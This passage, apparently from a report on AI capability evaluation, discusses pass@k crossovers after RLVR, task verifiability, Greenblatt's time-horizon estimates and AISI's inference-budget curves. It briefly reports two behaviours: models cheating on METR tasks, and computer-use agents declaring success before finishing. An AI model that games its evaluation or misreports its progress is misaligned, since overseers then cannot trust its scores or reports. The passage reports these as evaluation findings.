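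Yang (2026) re-examined the crossovers in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Researchers usually estimate the whole pass@k curve from one set of answers, so neighbouring points rise and fall together, and separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves cross. Yang counts a crossover as established only if a confidence band for the difference between the two curves at every k lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

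By this standard, only one of nine publicly released RLVR models showed a crossover at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. It did so narrowly, and no model did after a correction for multiple tests. The curves visibly crossed for all four of the models that Yue and colleagues had also used, but chance could explain this for three of them. These results weaken the 2025 evidence but don't refute it, because tests of this size often miss a small loss. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting the fitted loss.

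The token limit matters because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers ran out, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and the two models' curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but within the margin of error, and at 32,000 the crossover was statistically supported. The 8,000-token limit had hidden a real loss in the trained model by cutting off more of the base model's answers. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models ran out more often than the base model and scored below it at every k tested.

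Some crossovers remain after these checks. On 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at pass@1, but each lost about two points at pass@128. Two models with seven billion parameters showed no loss that the data supported, and one of them, AceReason-7B, outscored its base model at every k up to 128.

Each of the two smaller models lost 33 problems to training. Yang calls these problems "locked", meaning that the base model solved them at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did. Yang's figures imply that each trained model also solved about a dozen problems that its base had not. Nearly all the answers to the locked problems were complete, and more than half converged on a single wrong result. On one geometry problem, DeepScaleR's base model reached the right answer, 179/250, but the trained model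 gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, even though it could identify in its reasoning the step that led to the right answer. When given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to a locked problem, ProRL finished correctly in only 17% of attempts.

Some locked problems are probably due to bad luck. If a model has a 1-in-128 chance of solving a problem, it will fail 128 times in a row about 37% of the time, even if training changes nothing. But chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because in a related run, 13 of 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

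Training made hard problems easier on average, but a minority of 2–3% caused the entire loss at large k. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested the versions on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, a gap within the margin of error, although one version had trailed by more than the margin at a smaller number of attempts. A version fine-tuned on written solutions never fell behind the base model and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

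### A theorem and its assumptions

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu describes a model as a fixed set of solution strategies, where strategy j has weight wⱼ, the probability that the model picks it. If fⱼ is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, training changes the weights according to

new wⱼ ∝ old wⱼ · e^(τfⱼ).

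Here τ is the amount of training, and the new weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Training shifts weight toward the strategies that succeed more often.

The two-problem example fits this description. Suppose strategy A solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, while strategy B solves the second 7.5% of the time and never solves the first. A base model that picks A a third of the time and B otherwise has success rates of 0.30 and 0.05 on the two problems. Training makes the model pick A more often because A has the higher average success rate. If the model ends up always picking A, its success rates are 0.90 and 0.

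Liu's theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any update that raises pass@1 must then lower the success rate on some problem. A guaranteed crossover also requires that only strategies with below-average success solve the hardest problems. Both assumptions hold in the example.

Real models may well violate them. A model that sometimes gives up early, for example, could move weight from that "strategy", which solves nothing, to A and B without losing anything. Liu also gives a case with three strategies, each the best at one problem, where replacing the other two with a near-generalist raises the average success rate by 17 points and makes no problem harder. A habit like checking one's result could plausibly have the same effect across many problems at once.

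A more basic limitation is that training in this model can't add new strategies or change the success rates of existing ones, so Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" partly follows from the model's assumptions. The theorem is more useful as an explanation of how the losses can arise. Liu makes no claims about particular language models beyond what published curves show.

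### Training that raises pass@256

Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve by targeting those that give ordinary RLVR no signal. In each of three rounds, the model attempts every training problem 256 times to find the boundary of what it can solve, trains on a stronger model's solutions to about twenty problems near that boundary, and then trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

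The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so this isn't a clean test of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model expands what a model can solve. But a few dozen solutions are very unlikely to have contained the answers to the test problems. They more likely showed a way of working that the teacher had been told to demonstrate, such as trying several approaches and checking them against each other. If so, some of the problems that the base models failed 256 times may have been closer to their reach than those failures suggested.

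In *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning itself seems to have added to the model's abilities. *AUXSPEC* fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning to teach it to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, in the proof assistant Lean. The fine-tuned model reached 85.7% with 256 attempts, while the version with reinforcement learning reached 88.2% with only eight. Across the 300 problems, with 256 attempts at each, the version with reinforcement learning solved 33 that the fine-tuned model did not and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

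Part of the explanation may be the reward, which gave credit for partial progress. For example, a specification that failed to compile scored 0.1, and one that compiled but failed to run its tests scored 0.2. In 37% of the 27-billion-parameter model's groups for this task, no answer passed. The model would have learned nothing from these groups if rewards were only 1 or 0, but the graded rewards differed between answers in 88% of them. The model also practised repairing failed answers using error messages.

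The comparison starts from a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show what the original Qwen model would have managed in 256 attempts. It is still evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model past what its starting point finds by repeated sampling. Mistakes by the automatic graders are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed.

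### What "could" means at 256 attempts

If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, saying it "could" solve the problem stretches the meaning of the word. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their values of k are within practical limits. But lucky guesses are still possible within those limits. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would get an average of 64% of the problems right at least once.

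The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of the six hardest AIME problems that the base model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning, so few of those successes were pure luck. Large-k results are easier to trust in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guesswork is nearly impossible.

An evaluator worried about a determined attacker should count a model as able to write a program even if only one of its 256 attempts works, since a test suite can identify the working one. The same success rate is of little use for legal briefs, because somebody would have to read all 256 to find the good one.

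The difference between rare and reliable success is even larger for tasks with several steps. Suppose a task has three independent steps and the model succeeds at each with probability 0.05. It completes the whole task about once in 8,000 attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.90, the model completes the task 73% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but 256 attempts would almost certainly have produced no complete solution. Training on the whole task would also have had almost no successes to reward until the steps became more reliable. So even if RLVR only makes existing steps more reliable, it can enable a model to complete tasks that the base model had no practical chance of completing.

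Whether reinforcement learning reveals an ability or adds one is partly a matter of degree. A rise in success rate from 30% to 90% on one problem is elicitation by any standard. A rise from one in 8,000 to 73% might count as elicitation to someone studying how training works, but an evaluator forecasting what a model will do should treat it as a new ability.

### From small models to frontier training

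Most of the evidence for crossovers comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics problems in a single answer. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results, would overcome the limit. Yang's four GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, while the training of DeepScaleR and ProRL used 17 to 30 times as many. The contrast between the 1.5-billion and seven-billion-parameter models suggests that size may matter, but their developers had also trained them differently.

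Results for coding agents suggest larger gains, though they cover few attempts. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned agent's pass@1 on 270 real software problems from 35.2% to 43.0% and its pass@8 from 51.1% to 60.7%. The gain was slightly larger with eight attempts than with one. However, the crossovers that Yang confirmed at 32,000 tokens began after the tenth attempt, so eight attempts were too few to show a crossover.

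*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to frontier scale. It applied reinforcement learning alone to Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, using 1,700 tasks. Pass@1 rose from 1.4% to 12.1% on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks, and from 0% to 7.6% on its revised version, Terminal-Bench 4. The starting model almost always failed these tasks, but a single-attempt score of zero doesn't rule out a success rate of one in a hundred.

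The small-model results are therefore weak evidence that frontier training will stay within what a base model can already do. A direct test would give a frontier model the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, with hundreds of attempts and a generous token limit. Evaluators with access to earlier versions of a model have reason to test those too, because Yang's locked problems show that a trained model can consistently fail problems its base model sometimes solves.

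## Why verifiable tasks respond most to elicitation

Repeated attempts and reinforcement learning both depend on a verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether an answer is right. An evaluator who samples 200 answers uses the verifier to find a right one, and a training algorithm uses it to select which answers to reinforce. Some tasks allow a much better verifier than others, which helps explain why elicitation raises scores more in programming and mathematics than elsewhere.

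### What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable if it has a reliable verifier that takes few resources to run. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and the same task can be easy to verify in some respects and hard in others.

Checks differ in how much money, computing or expert time they need. Running the two tests in Anthropic's login example takes almost none, but finding out whether a change improves a full-scale training run may take another full-scale run. A check can also be slow without using these resources. For example, checking a forecast of next year's election result only requires waiting a year.

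A verifier is unreliable if it accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. For example, two login tests that only check whether wrong passwords are refused would accept a program that refuses every password.

Some verifiers also return more than a pass or fail result, such as the share of tests passed or an error message that points to a faulty line. This feedback shows how close an attempt is and what to fix.

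Finally, it matters whether the agent can run the verifier while it works. On SWE-bench Verified, evaluators score the agent with hidden tests, so the agent has to write its own tests or submit its repair without knowing whether it will pass. The table compares four tasks.

| Task | Cost and speed of a check | Reliability | Graded feedback | Can the agent run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a program, with the original to compare against | Cheap, fast | High for whatever the tests cover | Yes | Yes |
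| Solve a competition problem that has an answer key | Almost free, instant | High for the answer, none for the reasoning | No | No |
| Speed up a full-scale training run | Very expensive, slow | Fairly high | Yes | Only at great expense |
| Choose a promising research question | Expensive, may take years | Low | Very little | No |

### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and an evaluator collects 200 independent answers. With a perfect verifier, the evaluator's chance of ending up with a right answer is pass@200, or

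1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

Without a verifier, the evaluator can only pick an answer at random, and the chance that it is right is still 2%.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and suppose it accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.02 and f = 0.01, about four of the 200 answers are right and 196 are wrong. The verifier accepts the four right answers and about two of the wrong ones, so an evaluator who picks one accepted answer will be right about 67% of the time. Collecting 20,000 answers wouldn't raise this share, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow in proportion.

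Harder problems need more reliable verifiers. If p falls to 0.001 and f stays at 0.01, only 9% of accepted answers are right.

Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones, 200 attempts still yield an accepted answer 87% of the time, and that answer is always right. More attempts can make up for the rejected answers.

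A second verifier with the same error rate would raise the share of right answers from 67% to 99.5% if the two made mistakes independently. Two test suites written by the same model probably miss some of the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The same arithmetic applies to training. If a developer trained the model with the verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about a third of the rewarded answers would be wrong at first. Rewarding a bad answer makes the model more likely to produce similar ones, whereas choosing one from a set of samples doesn't change the model.

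When only a person can check the answers, as with legal briefs, checking 200 of them can easily take longer than writing a good one by hand.

### Training beforehand and correcting mistakes along the way

Ryan Greenblatt, first author of the 2024 paper on password-locked models, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering) that easy verification helps AI models in two ways. One is that developers can improve their models on tasks they can score, both by training on those tasks with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and by using the scores to choose between ways of building a model. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise holds, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), that reinforcement learning is limited to capabilities with verifiable rewards.

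The agent can also correct itself during the task. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and runs them again, for as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision then usually wastes some time without ruining the result.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. Without checks, the agent finishes correctly with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it tests each step and redoes any that fail, using tests that catch 98% of errors and never reject correct work, its chance of success rises to about 90%, with only about 5% more steps. To reach 90% by repeating the whole task without checks along the way, an evaluator would need about 390 full attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out a successful one.

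The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can fix the ones it finds. Greenblatt says the loop helps most when the agent can make progress in small steps and a good test suite is not too hard to write and easy to run. He adds that distributed systems and software that relies heavily on algorithms are harder to build this way.

With checking, the agent in the example can complete tasks of about 660 steps half the time, compared with about 14 steps without it. An agent that noticed and repaired every error could handle a task of any length. For this reason, Greenblatt expects time horizons on such tasks to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the one before.

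He therefore distinguishes tasks that an agent can easily check for itself, tasks that developers can check for training and evaluation but the agent cannot, and tasks that are harder for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If he is right, models do better on checkable tasks more because they can correct their mistakes as they work than because they were trained on such tasks. The two explanations are hard to separate, because developers are likely to train on the kinds of tasks that agents can check. METR has suggested both to explain why agents do better on MirrorCode, a benchmark of rebuilding programs, than on METR's own task suite.

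### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's main claim is about software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need ideas missing from the internet. He estimates that AI models' 50% time horizon on these tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and he considers a factor well over 100 plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. If a model's horizon on METR's suite were ten hours, a factor of 20 would mean a horizon of 200 hours, or five working weeks, on these tasks.

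Greenblatt's direct estimate of the horizon for models publicly available on 1 March 2026 was between one month and several years. It assumes good elicitation and a budget for tokens and experiments roughly equal to the cost of a human doing the same work. He also thinks horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

Differences this large between kinds of work are not unusual. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* reports that METR's method gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Kwa attributes this gap partly to poor perception, so verifiability can't be the only cause of the differences in horizons.

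Greenblatt based his estimate partly on his own runs, using a scaffold he had written to coordinate AI agents. Two of these runs were software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One run produced a program that matched or nearly matched a large closed-source product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other seemed likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

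The agents needed some human help. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, some of which he reused for other tasks. He also had to remind the agents to keep going, follow the agreed priorities and clean up their code, which was low quality.

He also gave the agents an AI research task of improving something that people had already optimised well. The agents made as much progress as a strong human professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and dividing their time between them, and mostly made small adjustments and waited for experiments to finish.

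Greenblatt describes this research task as easy and cheap to verify too, so a shortage of good ideas and the limited room for improvement explain the gap between months of progress and about a week better than verifiability does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly warns that people may confuse tasks that need more general and abstract thinking with tasks that are hard to verify.

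These figures are one researcher's estimates. Greenblatt has not disclosed the tasks, so nobody else can repeat the runs or check how long people would need. METR, by contrast, mostly relies on timed attempts by skilled people to measure how long the tasks in its suite take.

Such estimates can differ widely even for a program that anyone can inspect. Greenblatt's other evidence includes a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He thinks it represents about a year of one person's work. A commenter replied that the compiler handled only the easier parts of the job and was over 100,000 times slower than a real one, and estimated the work at a month or more. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic had been open about the limitations and that a compiler that doesn't optimise its output will naturally be slow. Their estimates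 still differ by up to a factor of about ten.

METR might also have elicited its agents less well than Greenblatt did. Greenblatt believes that scaffolds that make agents write tests and work against them could moderately improve results on METR's suite, but that most of the gap comes from the tasks. Many of the tasks that models still fail in METR's suite are harder to check, harder to solve in small steps, or not typical software engineering. He says scaffolds matter most when a task would naturally fill at least a third of the model's context window. This suggests that a model with an ordinary scaffold could score close to its best on short tasks but far below it on very long ones.

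### Reliability on long tasks

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these software tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. Another commenter pointed out that a task made of many easy, independent steps should not produce such a wide gap. If the agent has the same small chance of failing in every hour of work, the ratio between the two horizons is

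ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6.

A 50% horizon of one year would then go with a 90% horizon of about eight weeks.

The commenter suggested that some tasks contain a trap, a part that needs judgement or a new idea and that stops the agent. Greenblatt agreed that some tasks contain parts that are hard for AI models. Suppose that 15% of tasks contain such a part, whatever their length, and that the agent always fails those tasks. It could still complete half of the tasks at some very long length, but its success rate wouldn't reach 90% at any length. A 50% horizon of a year therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the agent to finish a typical month-long project.

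### The objection that these tasks are many small ones

The most substantial criticism in the LessWrong discussion came from a commenter who questioned whether these tasks are really long. For agents with very large budgets, the commenter proposed instead measuring how many hours each person would need if an unlimited number of people worked on the task in turn.

Rebuilding an existing program is the clearest case. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write a fix and run the tests to check that nothing else broke. They can do this without understanding the whole project, and the next person can take up another failing test. Looking for security flaws is similar, since people can search different places and then follow up the best leads.

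Suppose a project consists of 500 separate two-hour repairs. One person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months, so it is a 1,000-hour task by METR's definition. But an agent that can reliably work for two hours could finish it one repair at a time. The commenter thought the horizon for Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week by the alternative measure.

The objection also fits the faults in the agents' code. A large team working from tests, with little knowledge of the whole program, would probably write code that is hard to maintain and make many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover. The commenter saw roughly this pattern in programs rebuilt by AI. On this view, the agents succeed on the longest tasks mainly because the work is easy to divide, and less because they were trained on similar tasks. They should therefore do much worse on equally long work that is hard to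 divide.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said that a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely by the commenter's measure. But he had assumed a budget between about 1% and 100% of what a human would cost, not an unlimited one. This matters because spending can rise either when tasks get larger or when an agent spends more relative to a human on the same task, a distinction that Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws. An agent that uses a thousand times more tokens on a task a thousand times longer has not become more expensive relative to a human.

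Greenblatt also defined the alternative measure more precisely. An agent has a divided-up horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before being replaced, with the team's total labour limited to about 100 times what the task would normally need. He argued that even a short divided-up horizon could have large effects, since much valuable work may be possible in one-week pieces. AI models may also be unusually good at working this way, because they can quickly pick up a project from clear written notes.

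The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, but thought AI would speed up easily divided work most and people would stay closely involved for longer.

A manager who wants to know how large a project an agent can complete needs the ordinary horizon for that kind of project. The commenter's measure is more useful for predicting how the agent will do on a different kind of project, because a project in which every decision depends on many earlier ones can't be divided into two-hour repairs.

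### A search for the effect in METR's own tasks

In June 2026, a researcher with access to METR's data tested whether verifiability also explains why some tasks in METR's suite are easier for AI models than others, and found almost no evidence that it does.

The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter the environment of each of METR's longer tasks and rate the task on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no questions. They included whether the agent could cheaply check its exact score, whether it received informative error messages, whether it could undo mistakes, whether the work needed new ideas and whether people could complete it in short shifts. The researcher then compared the ratings with how surprising the results of four models were, using

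surprise = predicted success rate − actual success rate.

The predicted rate comes from the model's time-horizon curve, so it depends only on how long the task takes people. If the predicted rate is 50% and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the surprise is −0.3, which means the task was easier for the model than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the surprise over Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

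The researcher had named three features in advance as the most promising. One combined being able to check a good approximation of the score with not needing new ideas, as in Greenblatt's account. All three had small and uncertain effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider set of features, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew gave a significant result in the expected direction. That result was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures. With so many features tested, it could easily be due to chance.

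The researcher still believes that AI models are much better at some kinds of task than at others, and gives several reasons why the analysis might not have shown this. All the tasks are software tasks that a computer can grade, so the suite includes little of the work that models should be worst at. Yes-or-no ratings are crude, and the researcher checked only some of them by hand. The human completion times are imperfect, and a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved without cheating. Several causes might also overlap in ways that no single feature captures.

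The narrow range of tasks explains only part of the result. Evaluators can grade every task automatically, but the agent can't always grade its own work automatically, and Greenblatt believes this difference matters most. The tasks therefore left some room for the effect to appear. It may have been partly hidden because a good test suite also helps people work faster, and the curve already accounts for human time, so it would show only the additional benefit to AI models.

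The analysis is weak evidence against the idea that ease of checking alone predicts which software tasks are easy for AI models. METR's suite doesn't cover work such as choosing research questions, so we can learn little from the analysis about the larger difference between such work and software. The researcher's best guess is that models do well on software tasks that resemble their training data or that they can solve by steady improvement.

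### Tasks that only look unverifiable

How easily a verifier can tell better answers from worse ones also depends on the answers a model produces. A researcher argued this in August 2026 after giving twelve models, released over about three years, three attempts each at the same task.

The task was to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety via debate. In the experiment, a small neural network has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

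GPT-3 quickly strayed from the task. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the difficult parts, and o1 built a real version of the debate in one of its three attempts. Code from o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors. In one case at this stage, a missing minus sign made the lying player cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

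The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 missed at least one. A test that reports only complete success would hide those years of progress and make the ability seem to have appeared suddenly.

The researcher also argued that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023. The attempts were so poor that a verifier could barely have distinguished between them. RLVR has the same difficulty on problems where every attempt fails. Once models could write partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

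This is only one example, and it is favourable because the original paper describes the experiment, so the researcher could list in advance what a correct version must contain. Nobody can write such a list for a research idea whose value will become clear only after years of further work. The example still shows that evaluators shouldn't call a task unverifiable just because current models fail it completely. They can first try to list what a partial solution would contain and check whether newer models meet more of those requirements.

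Some work is expensive to check however good the attempts are. If an AI model suggests an excellent change to a full-scale training run, confirming it still takes an expensive experiment. The model can't test hundreds of changes this way, so it has to choose well before it sees the results. Greenblatt thinks that using the resources for such experiments more efficiently than the best human experts would require research judgement at least equal to theirs. He thinks AI models are at least several years from having that judgement at the current rate of progress.

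## Capability as a curve over computing budget

An agent can correct its mistakes only while it has tokens left. If a test stops every attempt at one million tokens, a repair that takes three million counts as a failure, even if it was going well. A larger inference budget can help by letting the agent make either one long attempt, with room to explore, test its work and recover from mistakes, or many short attempts, any one of which may succeed.

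Suppose an evaluator can use ten million tokens on a task. If the task takes at least five million tokens, ten attempts of one million each will all fail, while one long attempt may succeed. If the task takes only half a million tokens, but the agent picks a hopeless approach half the time and never abandons it, one long attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and at least one of ten short attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time.

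A capability curve gives a model's score at every budget within a range. Evaluators can draw one from a single set of long runs by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached a right answer:

S(t) = share of attempts that reached a right answer within t tokens.

Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 3 and 12 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of one million tokens, 40% with five million and 60% with 20 million. A score taken while the curve is still rising, such as the 40% at five million, is a lower bound, because the same model in the same setup would score higher with more tokens.

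Capability curves have a small flaw when results for smaller budgets are taken from the early part of a longer run. METR (2026) notes in a review of capability metrics that people and agents may work differently when they expect to have a day than when they expect to have a week. The first million tokens of a 20-million-token run may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent would do if it knew it had only one million.

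### AISI's tests on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. The scaffold condensed the history when it passed 130,000 tokens and let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The researchers also used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

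The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the largest one tested. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, FrontierMath has advanced mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many subjects, and HealthBench has medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
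|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These figures are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The models differed widely on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback, the three GPT models levelled off before 64,000 tokens, and the Claude models levelled off well after that.

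The scores also depend on somebody being able to recognise a right answer. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget raised the score by 12.4 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and by 6.1 points when it wasn't. Nobody can give that feedback on a question whose answer is unknown, so the smaller gain is closer to ordinary use, though it still depends on someone picking out the right submission.

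AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, gives figures that sound larger. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to five million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. The summary doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the 22% is an average, it must be relative, because the models gained only 9.3 points over a wider range of budgets. Their final score averaged 41.7%, so a relative gain of 22% would mean a rise from about 34%. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points to a final score of 62.5% is a similar relative gain of 23%.

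The 25% for software is probably relative too, which would make it about 13 percentage points, but McFadyen and colleagues don't report the gain between those two budgets, so it could also mean 25 percentage points. Either reading is compatible with the small software gains in the table, because those start at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, after the models had already made most of their progress.

In AISI's suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained and automatically checked, the models solved about 8% (about six tasks) only with budgets above ten million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. The result first appeared in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular. The study found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while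 older models gained less.

In that study, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining 5.4 points from 5% would take two million extra tokens, but gaining another 5.4 from 30% would take 50 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the same pattern in charts with a logarithmic budget axis, where a straight line can look like steady progress although each further point requires exponentially more compute.

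### One long attempt or many short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the largest budget ten ways raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Questions on Humanity's Last Exam need few tokens, so ten short attempts began to outscore one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath this took nine or ten million, presumably because each attempt needed close to a million tokens to make progress.

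Newer models gained less from splitting the computing budget into short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt. An evaluator who tests new models only with many short attempts could therefore miss some of their progress.

The best way to divide a token budget can also lie between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed coding agents on open-ended optimisation problems and rated their solutions with Elo, the system used for chess players. After the scaffold had condensed an agent's history a few times, the agent improved no faster than it would have by starting again and keeping the best result. On one packing problem with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. Under the usual Elo formula,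 the three-session solutions would win about 82% and 89% of those comparisons. This result comes from a single problem, and three sessions would not be best everywhere.

### The plateau on HealthBench

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger barely raised them. AISI's explanation is that extra budget helps little when an agent can't check its own work.

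But the models hardly used the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent, and at least 99.5% of the HealthBench attempts ended this way. The curve is therefore flat because these models soon settled on an answer in a scaffold that gave them no tools, and it doesn't show how spending ten million tokens on searching the medical literature would affect their scores. McFadyen and colleagues list missing knowledge, an insensitive grader and an unsuitable scaffold as possible causes of the flat curve.

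There is some evidence that better answers were possible. When the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Part of this gain may come from grading errors. The grader was a small model whose scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors average out because they go in both directions, but keeping the best of ten attempts favors answers that were graded too high. If errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer truly worth 0.20 would pass the threshold 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The errors tended to fall on the same questions, so they would inflate the success rate less than this, but the inflation may not be zero.

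Performance can also plateau because an agent stops too soon. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that more steps and a longer memory at first kept small models from repeating themselves or stalling. The gains then levelled off as the agents increasingly declared success before they had finished.

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. A flat curve can therefore gain at most 0.3 points in that doubling, or three attempts in a thousand, so chance can easily change whether a curve counts as flat. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten models tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

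On The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise with 32 steps, two of five models levelled off by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at a low score, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the steps. Describing both only as "plateaued" would hide this difference, so reports need to include the score as well.

### Time horizons at two budgets

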